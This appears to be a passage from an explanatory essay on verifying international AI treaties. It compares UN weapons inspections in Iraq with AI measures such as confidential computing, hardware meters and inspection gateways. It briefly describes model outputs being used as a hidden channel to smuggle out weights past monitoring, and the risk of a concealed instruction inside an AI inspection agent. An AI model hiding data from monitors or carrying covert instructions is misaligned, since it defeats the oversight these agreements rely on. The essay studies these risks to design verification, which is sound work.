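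*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would give the United States and China inspection results and monitoring data for their own verification work, which would build on their intelligence services. Neither government could then filter the data for the other, but both intelligence services would lawfully receive whatever inspectors collected. Amorim's panel, by contrast, wanted intelligence to flow only to the inspectors. Equal access seems reasonable for chip counts, but it would be dangerous for notes from interviews with engineers.

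### Access wider than the question

Nuclear scientists have worked for years on ways to prove that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one method, the *information barrier*. A detector measures the object, and electronics or software hide the readings and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. In another version, the instrument compares the object with a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from deployed missiles.

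The two sides then have to trust the barrier, which could hide a second function, as UNSCOM's relays reportedly did. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes an instrument that never records the detailed readings and needs no digital hardware that inspectors would have to authenticate.

A yes-or-no rule would have barred UNSCOM's radio recordings. An instrument to replace them would have been hard to build, because it would have had to recognise when a coded, indirect conversation contained an order to hide documents. The rule would not have affected the antennas, since the relays' official job was only to carry pictures.

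At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is *confidential computing*, a hardware feature that lets two parties put encrypted data into a chip that will run only a program both have approved. The inspector supplies a test and the developer supplies the model. Only the result comes out, so the inspector doesn't see the model's weights and the developer doesn't see the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

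Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

Even an instrument that works perfectly can reveal secrets if inspectors may ask it any question. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility in a million, so an agreement would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. It would also need a procedure for handling a failing result. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation if that doesn't resolve it. In that investigation, people would probably have to see what the instrument was meant to keep from them.

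### How ready are these measures?

Inspectorates could already employ their own staff, choose equipment at random and accept escorts, because none of these safeguards needs new technology. Nuclear inspectors have accepted escorts for decades. Most of the technical measures will take longer.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the mechanisms treaties need most were still in research and development. They include on-chip meters that count computing operations, and proofs that a training run took place as declared. Scher and Thiergart had estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. This processor monitors an AI chip from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed verification with such processors as needing research.

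The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues described in June 2026 had not been demonstrated in hardware, but they thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The largest gap they found was that a cheating host could hide data in its model's ordinary answers to customers. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Inspectors could close most of this gap if they could reproduce the model's answers exactly, which some developers' software already makes possible under fixed conditions.

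Cankaya and colleagues avoided jointly trusted processors because these are so hard to check. They cite an April 2026 survey from Oxford which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture.

Political acceptance is harder to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a July survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. Those disputes took up much of UNSCOM's time in Iraq.

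### What inspectors lose without national intelligence

Cutting an inspectorate off from intelligence services altogether would be the strictest protection against spying, but the inspectors might then find less. *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (The Washington Post, June 1992) argued that the inspectors' success had "always depended on intelligence", and reported that they were running out of leads. The UN had just begun unannounced helicopter flights to suspected sites, partly to make up for the dwindling leads.

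Blix's experience seems to point the other way. In Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, an edited version of his June 2003 interview, he said UNMOVIC had visited many sites that intelligence agencies suggested and found something at only three. None of the finds related to weapons of mass destruction. He also said the IAEA's big discoveries about Iraq's nuclear programme came from patient research and from talks with Jaffar Dhai Jaffar, a senior Iraqi nuclear official.

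The American tip about the calutrons is better evidence, because in 1991 Iraq still had a lot to hide. Blix also wanted inspectors to use intelligence, and he was proud that UNMOVIC had accepted the agencies' help while remaining independent of them.

A one-way rule like UNMOVIC's is therefore better than a complete break with intelligence agencies, even if governments offer less when they get nothing back. Amorim's panel allowed some discussion with the agencies to clarify their information. It also expected governments to share more with an inspectorate they trusted to keep secrets.

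For AI, the loss would matter most when inspectors search for undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could rely much more on their own devices and records.

### People or machines?

Inspectors remember what they see, and neither employment contracts nor equipment checks can change that. AI agents have a clear advantage here because their operators could delete them after an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might examine a developer's code and models inside a secure computer, and say that human testers would make confidentiality harder to protect. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex claims without revealing secrets. But each government would suspect an agent that the other had trained, and a hidden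 instruction in a model might be harder to find than an antenna in a relay.

A neutral inspectorate has a similar problem, because its neutrality helps only if both governments believe in it. Iraq dismissed even UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM. With a technical system, the question becomes who made the device rather than who employs the inspectors. That is easier to settle, because engineers can take a device apart to check it but have no comparable way to check a person's loyalties. The optical splitter is promising because the host can check for itself what data is sent over the line.

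Inspectors are still better than monitoring devices at finding what nobody has declared. An inspector can follow a tip to an unlisted building or notice that an engineer's story has changed, while a gateway device records only what happens at its own data centre. Without inspectors, governments would have to rely more on their own intelligence services to find hidden sites. Technical monitoring also requires people to install the devices and return to check the seals.

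Since an early agreement would have to rely mainly on human inspectors, its safest version would probably use a small staff employed directly by the inspectorate and limit them to counting chips and checking equipment in data centres. This would leave much of the training unchecked until the technical measures were ready. A government that feared a rival's secret training run more than exposing its own methods might want wider access, and would have to grant its rival the same access in return.
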